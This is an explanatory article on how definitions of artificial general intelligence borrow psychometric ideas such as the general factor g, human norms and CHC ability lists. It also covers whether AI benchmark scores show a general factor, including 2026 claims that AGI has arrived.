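# Psychometric assumptions in definitions of artificial general intelligence

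## How intelligence tests produce a general factor

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI with broad, human-level ability, but definitions vary. Several of these definitions, and several indexes that rank AI models, use ideas from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities and traits with tests. These ideas include a general factor of intelligence, a standard list of human abilities, a human norm and a single overall score. Psychologists have disputed them for a century. Some of their objections also apply to machines, while others depend on facts about people. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how an IQ test works and where the general factor comes from.

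### How an IQ test gets its scale

An IQ test is a set of short tests, called subtests, on different kinds of problem. The leading one for adults in American clinics is the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, whose fifth edition (the WAIS-5) came out in 2024. Its overall score, the Full Scale IQ, combines the results of seven subtests. People define words in one subtest, copy patterns with blocks in another, and match symbols to numbers under a time limit in a third.

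Forty correct answers mean little until someone knows how many other people get right. The publisher therefore first gives the test to a norm group, the sample of people whose scores define what counts as average. Winter, Trudel and Kaufman (2024), in *Wait, Where’s the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*, describe the one behind the WAIS-5: 2,020 people aged 16 to 90, whose mix of age, sex, ethnicity, education and region closely matched US census data. A formula then turns a raw score into an IQ:

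IQ = 100 + 15 × (x − m) / s

Here x is the person's raw score, m is the average raw score of the norm group at the same age, and s is that group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its scores spread. Publishers use smoothed tables that follow the same logic. By convention, the average is set to 100 and each standard deviation to 15 points, so someone one standard deviation above the average gets 115. If scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115 and roughly 2% score below 70.

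An IQ is therefore a position within a reference population, and it changes when that population does. In *Cognitive Aging Revisited*, Winter, Dale and colleagues (2025) scored WAIS-5 test-takers of every age against the norms for people aged 25 to 34. Those aged 85 to 90 averaged 77.8. They would average about 100 against their own age group, because the test is normed so that each age group's average is 100.

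Norms also go out of date. For most of the past century, Americans' performance rose by about 3 IQ points a decade (the Flynn effect), so old norms yield inflated scores. Correcting for this mattered for a death row prisoner whom Winter and colleagues call Jerome D. He scored 80 on a test with norms 16.5 years old, in a state that rules out a diagnosis of intellectual disability above an adjusted IQ of 75. The standard correction of 0.3 points a year lowered his score to 75, and he received the diagnosis, which protected him from execution. Winter and colleagues' newer estimate, 1.2 points a decade, would have left him at 78. That estimate is still very uncertain, because it comes from two small samples and from tests whose make-up had changed between editions.

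### The positive manifold

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together, from −1 (one rises exactly as the other falls) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect match). In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman published correlations between school performance and simple sensory tests. His 123 subjects included village schoolchildren in Berkshire and boys at an expensive preparatory school. The sensory tests measured the smallest difference in pitch, brightness or weight that they could detect. He judged intelligence by exam results, teachers' rankings and, in the village, the opinions of the two oldest pupils about which schoolmates had common sense.

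At the preparatory school he compared six measures: classics, French, English, mathematics, music and pitch discrimination (the ability to tell two notes apart). All 15 correlations were positive, ranging from .40 between music and pitch discrimination to .83 between classics and French. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations among different ability tests the positive manifold. Later researchers have also found it outside English schools. For example, *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* reports that all 55 correlations among 11 tests were positive in a sample of 217 adults in Ecuador.

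Spearman also noticed that the subjects kept almost the same order whichever one he compared them with. Classics had the highest correlations, then French, and so on down to music. A single quantity behind all six measures would produce this order, because the correlation between any two measures would equal the product of their correlations with that quantity. Psychologists call these correlations with the quantity loadings. Loadings of about .96 for classics and .65 for music predict a correlation of .62 between the two subjects, and Spearman observed .63. He concluded that dissimilar mental tests correlate because they all draw on some common function, or group of functions. He added that this conclusion needed "a much vaster corroborative basis" before anyone accepted it as a general principle.

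### Computing a general factor

The general factor, or g, is the single statistical dimension that summarises these positive correlations. A common estimate is the first principal component, the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) defines g this way for people and applies the same calculation to AI models.

Suppose a group of people take K tests. The first step is to rescale each test so that its scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, which makes the total variance K. The next is to find weights, with squares that add up to 1, that spread the people's weighted sums as widely as possible. If every pair of tests has the same positive correlation r, no test deserves more weight than any other, so each gets 1/√K. The variance of the weighted sum then has two parts: K variances of 1, and K(K − 1) correlations of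 r, all divided by K. That comes to 1 + (K − 1)r. As a share of the total variance it is:

share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

A moderate average correlation between tests is enough to produce a dominant general factor. If ten tests all correlate at .4, the first component accounts for (1 + 9 × .4) / 10, or 46%, of the total variance. The other nine account for 6% each, so the first is nearly eight times as large as any other. Yet with a correlation of .4, scores on one test account for only 16% of the variance in another.

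| Share taken by the first component | r = 0 | r = .2 | r = .4 | r = .6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tests | 20% | 36% | 52% | 68% |
| 10 tests | 10% | 28% | 46% | 64% |
| 20 tests | 5% | 24% | 43% | 62% |

The first component's share of the variance also depends on the number of tests. Five completely uncorrelated tests still give a first component with 20% of the variance, so the percentage from a short battery overstates how much the tests have in common.

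Real correlations vary, but the formula works fairly well with their average. Spearman's 15 correlations among six tests average .61, for which the formula gives 68%, the same as the full calculation. Larger datasets on people give lower percentages. In *Spearman's g Found in 31 Non-Western Nations*, Warne and Burningham (2019) gathered 97 samples totaling 52,340 people and found that the first factor explained 45.9% of the variance on average, close to the worked example. They used factor analysis, a related method that tries to separate what tests share from what is specific to each.

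When all the correlations between tests are positive (a positive manifold), a theorem about tables of positive numbers guarantees that the first component gives every test a positive weight. Researchers can therefore always compute a general factor from a positive manifold, and doing so adds no new evidence about the mind.

### Three claims under one letter

People who say that g exists may mean that ability tests correlate positively, that one number summarises the scores well, or that one cause produces the correlations. The evidence for these claims differs a good deal.

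Researchers have observed that scores on different intelligence tests correlate, and few findings in psychology have been replicated as often. These correlations describe differences between people, so they cannot be calculated from the scores of a single person who takes each test once.

A single number can summarise test scores more or less well. A component that explains 46% of the variance leaves out more than half of it, and the rest can be important. In the ageing data from Winter and colleagues, people aged 85 to 90 averaged 77.8 overall by the norms for young adults, but that number is a poor guide to both their verbal problem-solving (91.7) and their processing speed (73.2).

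The claim about cause is the strongest of the three. Spearman suspected that the cause was a kind of mental energy, and other psychologists have proposed mental speed. McGrew, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures*, call the statistical summary "psychometric g" and the supposed mechanism in the brain "theoretical g", and complain that researchers routinely confuse the two. According to *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g*, most researchers accept that a general factor can describe the correlations but disagree about what it means. Someone can consistently accept the first two claims and reject the claim about cause.

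### Broad abilities and CHC theory

Spearman's own figures contained an exception to his rule. He took two Latin exercises and two French ones and worked out what each pair had in common, correcting for measurement error. On his theory, the two common elements should have correlated perfectly, but the correlation was .86. Tests that resemble each other evidently share something beyond g, and psychologists spent much of the following century sorting tests into clusters of similar ones.

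One widely accepted result is Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It arranges human abilities in three levels. At the bottom are many narrow abilities, such as holding a string of digits in mind for a few seconds. Above them are broad abilities, each of which groups related narrow ones. Most versions put g at the top, although Horn himself objected to it. The WAIS-5 reports separate scores for five areas that correspond to broad abilities in the theory:

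- verbal comprehension, which draws on knowledge of words and facts
- visual-spatial ability, for problems such as puzzles with shapes
- fluid reasoning, the solving of unfamiliar problems
- working memory, which holds information in mind while a person uses it
- processing speed on easy, familiar tasks

The levels come from repeated factor analysis. An analysis of the tests may yield several broad factors, and if people's standings on those factors also correlate, a second analysis can extract a general factor from them. In Warne and Burningham's collection, 71 of the 97 samples produced a single factor in the first analysis, and 23 of the other 26 produced one in the second.

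### The case for g in people

Psychologists judge a test by several standards. Reliability is how consistent its scores are, for example when the same person takes the test twice. Construct validity is how well the evidence supports treating a score as a measure of the intended ability. Predictive validity is how well a score predicts a later or separate outcome.

IQ tests are very reliable. Winter and colleagues report that when 201 people retook the WAIS-5 after about a month, their overall scores from the two sittings correlated at .93.

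*Still just 1 g (2008)* tested whether the general factor, g, depends on which tests a psychologist chooses. Five hundred Dutch seamen took five test batteries, and the researchers computed a general factor from each. The factors correlated at .95 or more, except in pairs that included the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which consists of four very similar puzzle tasks. The lowest of those correlations was .77. So the general factor hardly depends on the choice of tests if the battery is varied, but a narrow battery gives a somewhat different factor.

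General ability also predicts success at school and work. McGrew and colleagues doubt that g is a cause, but they accept that, among individual differences, it is the best single predictor of a wide variety of outcomes, and they describe its effect on school achievement as strong. *General mental ability in the world of work (2004)* makes the boldest claim about work, that general ability predicts both the level of job people reach and how well they perform in it, better than any other trait and better than experience.

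Estimates of the correlation between general ability and job performance have since fallen. In 1998 the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put it at .51. A 2022 reanalysis by Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered it to .31, and *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) gives .22 for data from this century. The estimated share of variance in performance that general ability accounts for has therefore dropped from about 26% to about 5%. Researchers still disagree about how much to adjust for employers who may already have screened out low scorers. Even the lowest estimate leaves a real relationship, though a much weaker one than the older literature suggested.

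Three disputes about g remain open. The first is about its cause, because many separate abilities that overlap or reinforce each other could also produce a positive manifold. The second is about validity, or whether tests measure the abilities they are named after. The third is about bias, or whether people of equal ability from different groups get equal scores.

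## What each definition of AGI takes from intelligence testing

The earliest descriptions of AGI did not include a test. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997 for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed. The AI researcher Shane Legg came up with it independently in 2001 as a book title. People who later wanted to define AGI precisely or measure it often turned to psychology, but they took different things from it.

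### Performance in every computable environment

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from ten definitions of human intelligence, most of them by psychologists. Nearly all describe an individual who pursues goals in partly unknown surroundings and therefore has to learn. Legg and Hutter condensed this into the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and then defined it mathematically.

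An environment, in their sense, is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards. One of their examples is a game in which two coins are tossed again and again, and the player wins money for guessing the number of heads. With fair coins the best guess is always one. With biased coins a good player notices the bias and changes the guess. The universal intelligence of an agent π is:

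Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment has about 1/1,000,000.

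The preference for simple environments comes partly from IQ tests. A test that asks for the next number in the series 2, 4, 6, 8 counts 10 as correct because it follows from the simplest rule, even though a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter wanted their measure to reward the same preference for simple rules. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it can only play chess. It scores lower than a crude program that records which actions led to reward, because that program can exploit some regularity in almost any environment.

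Legg and Hutter's measure gives a single number for general ability, but it is not g. The weights used to calculate g depend on which population takes the tests, while Legg and Hutter fix theirs in advance, so an agent would have a score even if no other agent existed. They rejected IQ-style norms because some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and because new technology would keep changing the population.

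They also rejected the most literal borrowing from intelligence testing, a 2003 proposal by Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski to count an agent as intelligent if it excels at all validated tests of human intelligence. Psychologists can safely assume that a person is not just a collection of special-purpose programs for answering IQ questions, but a machine could be exactly that and earn a respectable IQ while being almost useless at anything else.

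Nobody can calculate K exactly, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes Legg and Hutter's definition as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits determine almost the whole score. K also depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter argue that changing the language adds at most a constant number of bits, which is small for any reasonable language. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a difference of even 10 bits can change the weight about a thousandfold.

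Legg and Hutter's scale also does not specify a human-level score, which makes it harder to use for judging whether AGI has arrived. They did not know how a person would score, and they suggested that people might not score far above some learning algorithms.

### The 1994 statement behind "Sparks of AGI"

In 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", about OpenAI's model GPT-4. According to Krakauer, "Sparks" explicitly claims that large language models show a form of general intelligence, on the evidence that GPT-4 could solve novel tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. The paper built on a definition of intelligence written by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson, according to a web developer's note, *Linda Gottfredson* (2023).

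That definition comes from a 1994 statement organised by Gottfredson and signed by 52 experts. It describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that involves, among other things, reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. Legg and Hutter also quote the definition, and cite the statement for the view that standard intelligence tests all measure approximately the same thing.

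"Sparks" adopted a definition that describes intelligence as a general capability but gives no way to score anyone. This matters less for people, because tests already exist and people who do well on one tend to do well on others (the positive manifold), so a psychologist can generalise from a few tests. "Sparks" supported its claim of general capability with demonstrations on selected tasks. How far these justify conclusions about other tasks depends on whether abilities correlate in language models as they do in people.

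Legg and Hutter had a different reservation about such lists. They regarded intelligence as the effect of capacities like reasoning and planning, and thought a machine might achieve the same effect through capacities that people lack.

### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argued that AI researchers had mixed up two ideas of intelligence, skill at particular tasks and the ability to acquire new skills. Chollet matched these to the psychologist Raymond Cattell's distinction between crystallised intelligence, which is acquired knowledge and ability, and fluid intelligence, which people use on unfamiliar problems. CHC theory includes both.

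Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. For each task in a range, his formula compares how far the system had to generalise with how much knowledge it started with and how much experience it needed, then averages the results. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and learn to play a new game equally well, one after a hundred practice games and the other after ten million. A skill test would rate them the same, but Chollet would call the first far more intelligent. As Krakauer summarises the argument, developers can produce skill with enough training data, so a high benchmark score need not imply any general capacity to reason.

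Psychologists know this problem too, because most IQ tests measure what people know and whether they can solve one-off problems, and only indirectly how well they learn. A quick learner with little schooling may therefore score badly. Some psychologists have tried "dynamic" tests, in which the tester gives feedback after each problem and watches whether the person improves. These tests are expensive and give the tester more room for bias, as Legg and Hutter note, but a computer can do the testing when the subject is a machine. The ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, which began with Chollet's paper, put his idea into practice.

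Chollet's definition still has a human reference point, because he restricts the relevant tasks to those within human experience. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) criticises him for taking this assumption for granted.

### Percentiles of people

"Levels of AGI", which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, directly compares systems with a human norm. It separates generality, the range of tasks a system can handle, from performance, how well it does them. Performance levels are based on percentiles of skilled adults. "Competent" starts at the 50th percentile, "expert" at the 90th and "virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Morris and colleagues judge systems by what they can do, regardless of how they do it, and leave out physical tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find that exclusion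 puzzling, since physical tasks are no harder to test.

DeepMind's framework of March 2026 draws more on psychology. Burnell and colleagues divide general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing outputs such as speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. For each faculty, evaluators would give an AI system and a sample of adults the same range of unpublished tasks, then calculate the percentage of adults the system outperforms.

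The list resembles an IQ battery but differs in what it covers. Burnell and colleagues leave out processing speed, which the WAIS-5 includes, and recommend measuring it separately, because a machine's speed also depends on its hardware and network connection. They include direct perception of text, which people can read only through another sense such as sight or touch. They also accept that some human abilities may not matter for machines, and that machines will develop abilities missing from the list.

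The framework produces a profile of ten percentiles with no total score. Legg is a co-author, although he dismissed relative scores in 2007 and this framework depends on them. The change has a practical advantage because people can take the tests, whereas no one can calculate Υ.

Combining abilities is still difficult without a total score. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that is above the human median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the human sample. This holds for each faculty separately, but the half may be different people each time. If scores followed bell curves and every pair of faculties correlated at .5, only one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten. If the faculties were uncorrelated, it would be one in 1,024. The standard is more demanding when human abilities correlate less strongly. A system that just met it would have a much more even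 profile than most people.

### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI without reference to psychology, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*). A system could meet this definition even if its abilities didn't correlate with one another and it had nothing like human memory. In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed a similar "employment test", which would track progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably.

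These definitions rely on economic judgments instead. Applying them requires deciding which humans the system must outperform, whether "most" work means most jobs, hours or wages, and what counts as valuable. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that the charter makes a value judgment by treating work without an economic price as less important. But objections to g, or to a list of human mental abilities, do not apply to a definition that uses neither.

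### The inherited assumptions

The table compares the definitions on five assumptions. It includes *A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that scores AI models on ten equally weighted abilities from CHC theory.

| Definition | General factor | List of human abilities | Human norm | Single total | Equal units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
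| "Sparks of AGI" | In words only | Short list | Informal comparison | No | No |
| *On the Measure of Intelligence* | As inspiration | No, but human tasks | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Levels of AGI" | No | No fixed list | Skilled adults | One level | No |
| Burnell and colleagues | No | Ten faculties | Sample of adults | No | No |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Not required | Ten CHC abilities | Well-educated adult | Yes | Yes |
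| OpenAI's charter | No | No | People at work | Yes or no | No |

"Equal units" means that a point has the same value wherever it comes from. Anyone who adds or averages scores from different tasks relies on this, because a gain on one task can cancel out a loss on another. Percentiles only rank people, so their units aren't equal. On the IQ scale, moving from the 50th percentile to the 60th takes about 4 points, while moving from the 89th to the 99th takes more than 16.

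None of the seven definitions requires computing a general factor (g). They more often borrow human norms and lists of abilities, so most of them would still work if g were shown not to exist in machines, or in people.

### The arrival claims of September 2026

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. At the launch, the company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed his audience to "the AGI era" (Bauschard, 2026, *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*). Within days, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). It was his second such declaration that year. The first time, he cited the popularity of AI agents (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*).

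Brockman also said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither he nor Huang named a definition or a test. The society, a group for AGI researchers, therefore compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed. It found no generally accepted test. For two of the older proposals, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test of originality, it relied on evidence from earlier GPT models.

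On newer benchmarks, Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These are percentages of different tasks rather than positions in a norm group. Without human results on the same tasks, the differences may show only that some benchmarks are harder than others. Astra also did very well on ARC-AGI-3, but the organisation behind that benchmark warned that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

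The society also distinguished Astra's achievements from those of other models. OpenAI reported that a stronger internal model had generated a proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that OpenAI had then used Astra to formalise and verify the result. An IQ score describes only the person who took the test. The society likewise treated the internal model's achievement as evidence about OpenAI's progress, but not as evidence that Astra could have done it alone.

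By some definitions, AGI arrived years before Brockman and Huang said it did. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, interviewed by Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, separates generality from level of ability. For him, AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were general even though they were barely articulate, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, four academics similarly argued in a *Nature* comment that existing AI systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards".

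OpenAI's charter is harder to satisfy because it requires AGI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Bauschard, who writes about education, judged that the public evidence did not show Astra doing this. Brockman could therefore be right by Agüera y Arcas's definition and premature by his own company's, even if everyone agreed on what Astra can do. A standard based on efficient learning, like Chollet's, gives another reason to doubt that Astra qualifies. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet.

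DeepMind's framework required new tests. When Burnell and colleagues published it in March 2026, they found large gaps in the existing tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, offered outside researchers $200,000 in prizes for tests of these four faculties and of executive functions. Giving an AI system a percentile also requires results from a sample of people who have taken the same tests.

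## Whether AI benchmark scores show a general factor

Researchers test whether abilities correlate in language models as they do in people by treating the models as test-takers and benchmarks as the subtests of an IQ test. Nearly all of these researchers find positive correlations and a strong general factor. The factor's strength depends on which models and benchmarks they include, and is partly due to newer models being better than older ones at almost everything.

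### The first large study

Ilić and Gignac (2024) took the scores for *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* from Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models. The repository listed 3,862 models, many of them slight variations on one another, so they removed those with similar names and the same size, which left 591. Each model had scores on 12 tests. Nine came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on school and professional subjects, and the other three covered common sense, reading and school arithmetic.

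All the correlations between tests were positive, and they averaged .73, compared with the usual .45 to .50 for people. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in most human samples.

Some of that gap comes from the tests. The typical benchmark in the study had about 300 questions, and models don't get tired, so luck had little effect on the scores. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was .63. All 12 tests were also verbal, and the verbal subtests of the Wechsler scales correlate at .55 to .60 in people. The models' correlations look much less unusual next to those figures.

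Ilić and Gignac expected to find four broad abilities from CHC theory underneath the general factor. That model failed because it implied negative variances, which are impossible. A single-factor model also fitted poorly. They settled on a general factor plus a smaller one for knowledge and reading, and allowed three pairs of similar tests to correlate beyond what the factors explained.

They called the general factor "artificial general ability". They wrote that it was still unclear whether this factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning expertise acquired in training. Krakauer, however, describes them as having concluded that it reflects achievement.

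### One factor, three or eight

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) seem to disagree in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that the models' capabilities are "not monolithic". They found three factors: comprehension explained 33% of the variance, language modelling (predicting the next word of a text) 31%, and reasoning 17%.

The two results are more compatible than they look. Correlations in the 2023 data averaged .56, and if all the tests were equally correlated, that would give a first component with about 58% of the variance. Burnell and colleagues used a method that divides the shared variance among several factors, whereas principal component analysis gives as much of it as possible to the first component. Their factors correlated with one another, as broad abilities do in people; the correlation between comprehension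 and reasoning was .51. The data were also limited, since 17 of the 29 models were either versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 or products of another company, Cohere, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly.

The number of factors also depends on the rule for deciding how many to keep. Parallel analysis keeps a component only if it is larger than the components that random data of the same size would produce. In Ilić and Gignac's data, one factor met this criterion. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) applied parallel analysis to 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks and kept five. Small samples of random data contain large components by chance, so parallel analysis tends to miss minor factors in small samples that it can detect in samples of thousands.

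Other rules keep more factors. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon et al., 2025) studied 60 models on 44 benchmarks. According to *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), Maimon and colleagues recovered eight factors by keeping every component that accounts for more variance than a single test, up to a threshold for the total variance explained. We therefore can't say how many abilities language models have without specifying a stopping rule and a sample size.

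### Tests of agents, creativity and safety

Most of these tests consist of questions with short answers. AI companies now also build agents, which use tools and carry out tasks in many steps. If working as an agent required a quite separate ability, adding agentic benchmarks should weaken the general factor.

Zhu fixed the hypotheses in advance, then tested for a general factor in scores from a public leaderboard from July 2026. Four of its 12 benchmarks imitate paid work or tool use, including GDPval, a set of professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. All 12 scores were available for 96 configurations, each a single model at one reasoning setting. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. The four work-related benchmarks correlated with academic ones almost as strongly as with each other, and parallel analysis found no separate factor for them.

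Three factors predicted benchmark scores slightly better than a single average did. Zhu left out each work-related benchmark in turn and predicted it from the other 11. The average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The difference was larger than would be likely by chance, but the average predicted better than the three factors when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data less well.

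Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, used a much larger set of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, but had scores for only 23% of the model-benchmark pairs. They hid some of the known scores and tried to predict them from the rest. Predictions were best with two dimensions and got worse when more were added. One dimension was general capability, on which every benchmark had a positive weight. The other contrasted coding and the handling of long texts with web search by agents and competition mathematics.

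Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a similar pattern. In its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explains about half the variance, and a weaker one, of borderline statistical significance, contrasts agentic tasks with vision and mathematics. The weaker component is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Four of the five models at the coding end of Zeng and Papailiopoulos's second dimension were also Claude models. The two analyses place agentic benchmarks differently, but both separate models with Claude's profile from models that are better at mathematics.

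Epoch AI also reports a median rank correlation of .73 across 17 benchmarks (15 by another count on the same page). The median was .79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and .68 for benchmarks in different categories. An average correlation of .73 would imply a first component that explains about 75% of the variance, not the 50% found in the component analysis. Both analyses use Epoch AI's collection of scores, but they select different benchmarks, and the component analysis fills in missing scores from similar models. Such choices can evidently change the result by 25 percentage points. The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on the same dominant dimension. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out its method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, but accept that one number cannot fully describe what a model can do.

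AI scores on creative tasks also appear to show a general factor. In *AGC-Bench*, Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) gave 83 models creative tasks from 67 datasets and averaged the results in six domains, including humour, storytelling and science. One factor explained 81.5% of the variance. It correlated at .55 with a test of reasoning and .62 with a test of knowledge, and scores in the six domains remained correlated after the researchers controlled for reasoning. In a comparison of 201 people and 80 models on five tasks, the models performed more consistently across tasks than the people did, although the best person beat the best model.

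*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared benchmarks for the safety of AI agents and found a median correlation of only .22. The first component still explained 48.7% of the variance, about as much as in human intelligence data, so that percentage alone is weak evidence of a general factor. The component put AgentHarm, which tests whether agents refuse harmful requests, at the opposite end from two measures of capability, and it changed when the researchers left out the models of a single developer, Meta. Not every collection of AI benchmarks, therefore, produces a positive manifold.

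| Study | Test-takers | Tests | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warne and Burningham | 52,340 people | 97 separate samples | 45.9% on average |
| Epoch AI | Models with 8 or more scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About 50% |
| Kearns | 4,395 models | 19 | About 62% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 12 | 65.6% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) | 156 models | 10 | 75% |
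| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79.4% |
| Beaty and colleagues | 83 models | 6 creative domains | 81.5% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 6 to 42 models | 4 to 13 | 78% to 90% |
| Krakauer | 19 models | 5 | 90% |

Some of these figures come from principal component analysis and others from factor analysis, which usually gives lower ones. For example, Ilić and Gignac's average correlation would imply a first component that explains about 75% of the variance. The highest figures also come from the studies with the smallest samples and the fewest tests.

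### Why models are an unusual population

Suppose ten tests have nothing in common except that scores on all of them rise every year. If a model's release date accounts for half the variance in each test, any two of the tests will correlate at .5, and the first component will account for 55% of the total variance, more than in most human samples. Yet a model that did unusually well for its release date on one test would be no more likely than any other model to do so on the rest.

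Testing children of different ages together would create the same illusion of a general factor. In a group aged 6 to 16, vocabulary and puzzle-solving scores would correlate strongly because older children do better at both. IQ tests avoid this by using separate norms for each age, but most benchmark analyses pool models of all ages. Almost any test would rank GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, below Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and Epoch AI gives the example of a benchmark with results from both.

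Researchers remove the effect of release date by predicting each score from the model's release date and analysing only what is left over. When Zhu did this, the first factor's share of the tests' common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the true change could have been anything from a 5-point rise to a 33-point drop. Kearns instead removed the effect of model size, measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). The average correlation fell from .64 to .48, and the first component's share of the variance fell from about 62% to 49%.

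These corrections can also remove too much. Newer and larger models are more capable, so controlling for release date or size removes some real differences in ability along with the trend. The uncorrected figure is more useful for comparing models released years apart, while the corrected figure is better for a buyer choosing between two models from the same month.

Models also resemble one another more than people do. Most language models have similar designs and learn from overlapping collections of internet text. If developers all use the same methods and vary mainly the amount of computing power, their models can differ in only one important way, so almost any set of tests will show a dominant factor.

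Many models are also closely related, so a sample of hundreds may contain far fewer independent cases. Near-copies can distort the result in either direction. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the first factor's share of the common variance rose from 74.5% to 90.2%.

AI developers know which benchmarks their customers look at and can design models to do well on them, whereas nobody designs a person to do well on the Wechsler subtests. If a company works on all the popular benchmarks at once, the scores rise together, which strengthens the general factor even if each improvement took separate work. Specialising weakens it. Epoch AI attributes Claude's distinctive profile to Anthropic's focus on agentic coding, which did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

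Finally, benchmark saturation can make a general factor appear to weaken over time, even if the models' abilities remain just as closely related. Once most models score above 90% on a test, the remaining differences between them are small and depend more on chance, so the test's correlations with other tests fall. Evaluators then replace it with a harder test that few old models have taken. The new comparison covers a narrower range of ability, which lowers correlations again.

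### Did the general factor rise and fall?

Krakauer argues that the general factor in AI was strongest in 2023 and early 2024, when every company was training bigger models in much the same way, and that it declined once they began to specialise. The data are published scores for 39 models and 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025. Most of the analysis uses a set of four: MMLU, GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition problems) and HumanEval (programming). A second set adds GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

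| First component's share of variance | Four benchmarks | Five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 93% (22 models) | 90% (19 models) |
| All models, release-date trend removed | 81% | 77% |
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 79% (3 models) | |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (8 models) | 92% (7 models) |
| April to September 2024 | 80% (7 models) | 77% (7 models) |
| From September 2024 | 64% (4 models) | |

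The correction for release date is the most solid part of the analysis. Release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in each of the five benchmarks, which alone would produce a first component accounting for 58% to 78% of the variance. The benchmarks had more in common than release date, because after Krakauer removed the trend, all ten correlations were still positive, with an average of .71, and the first component accounted for 77% of the remaining variance.

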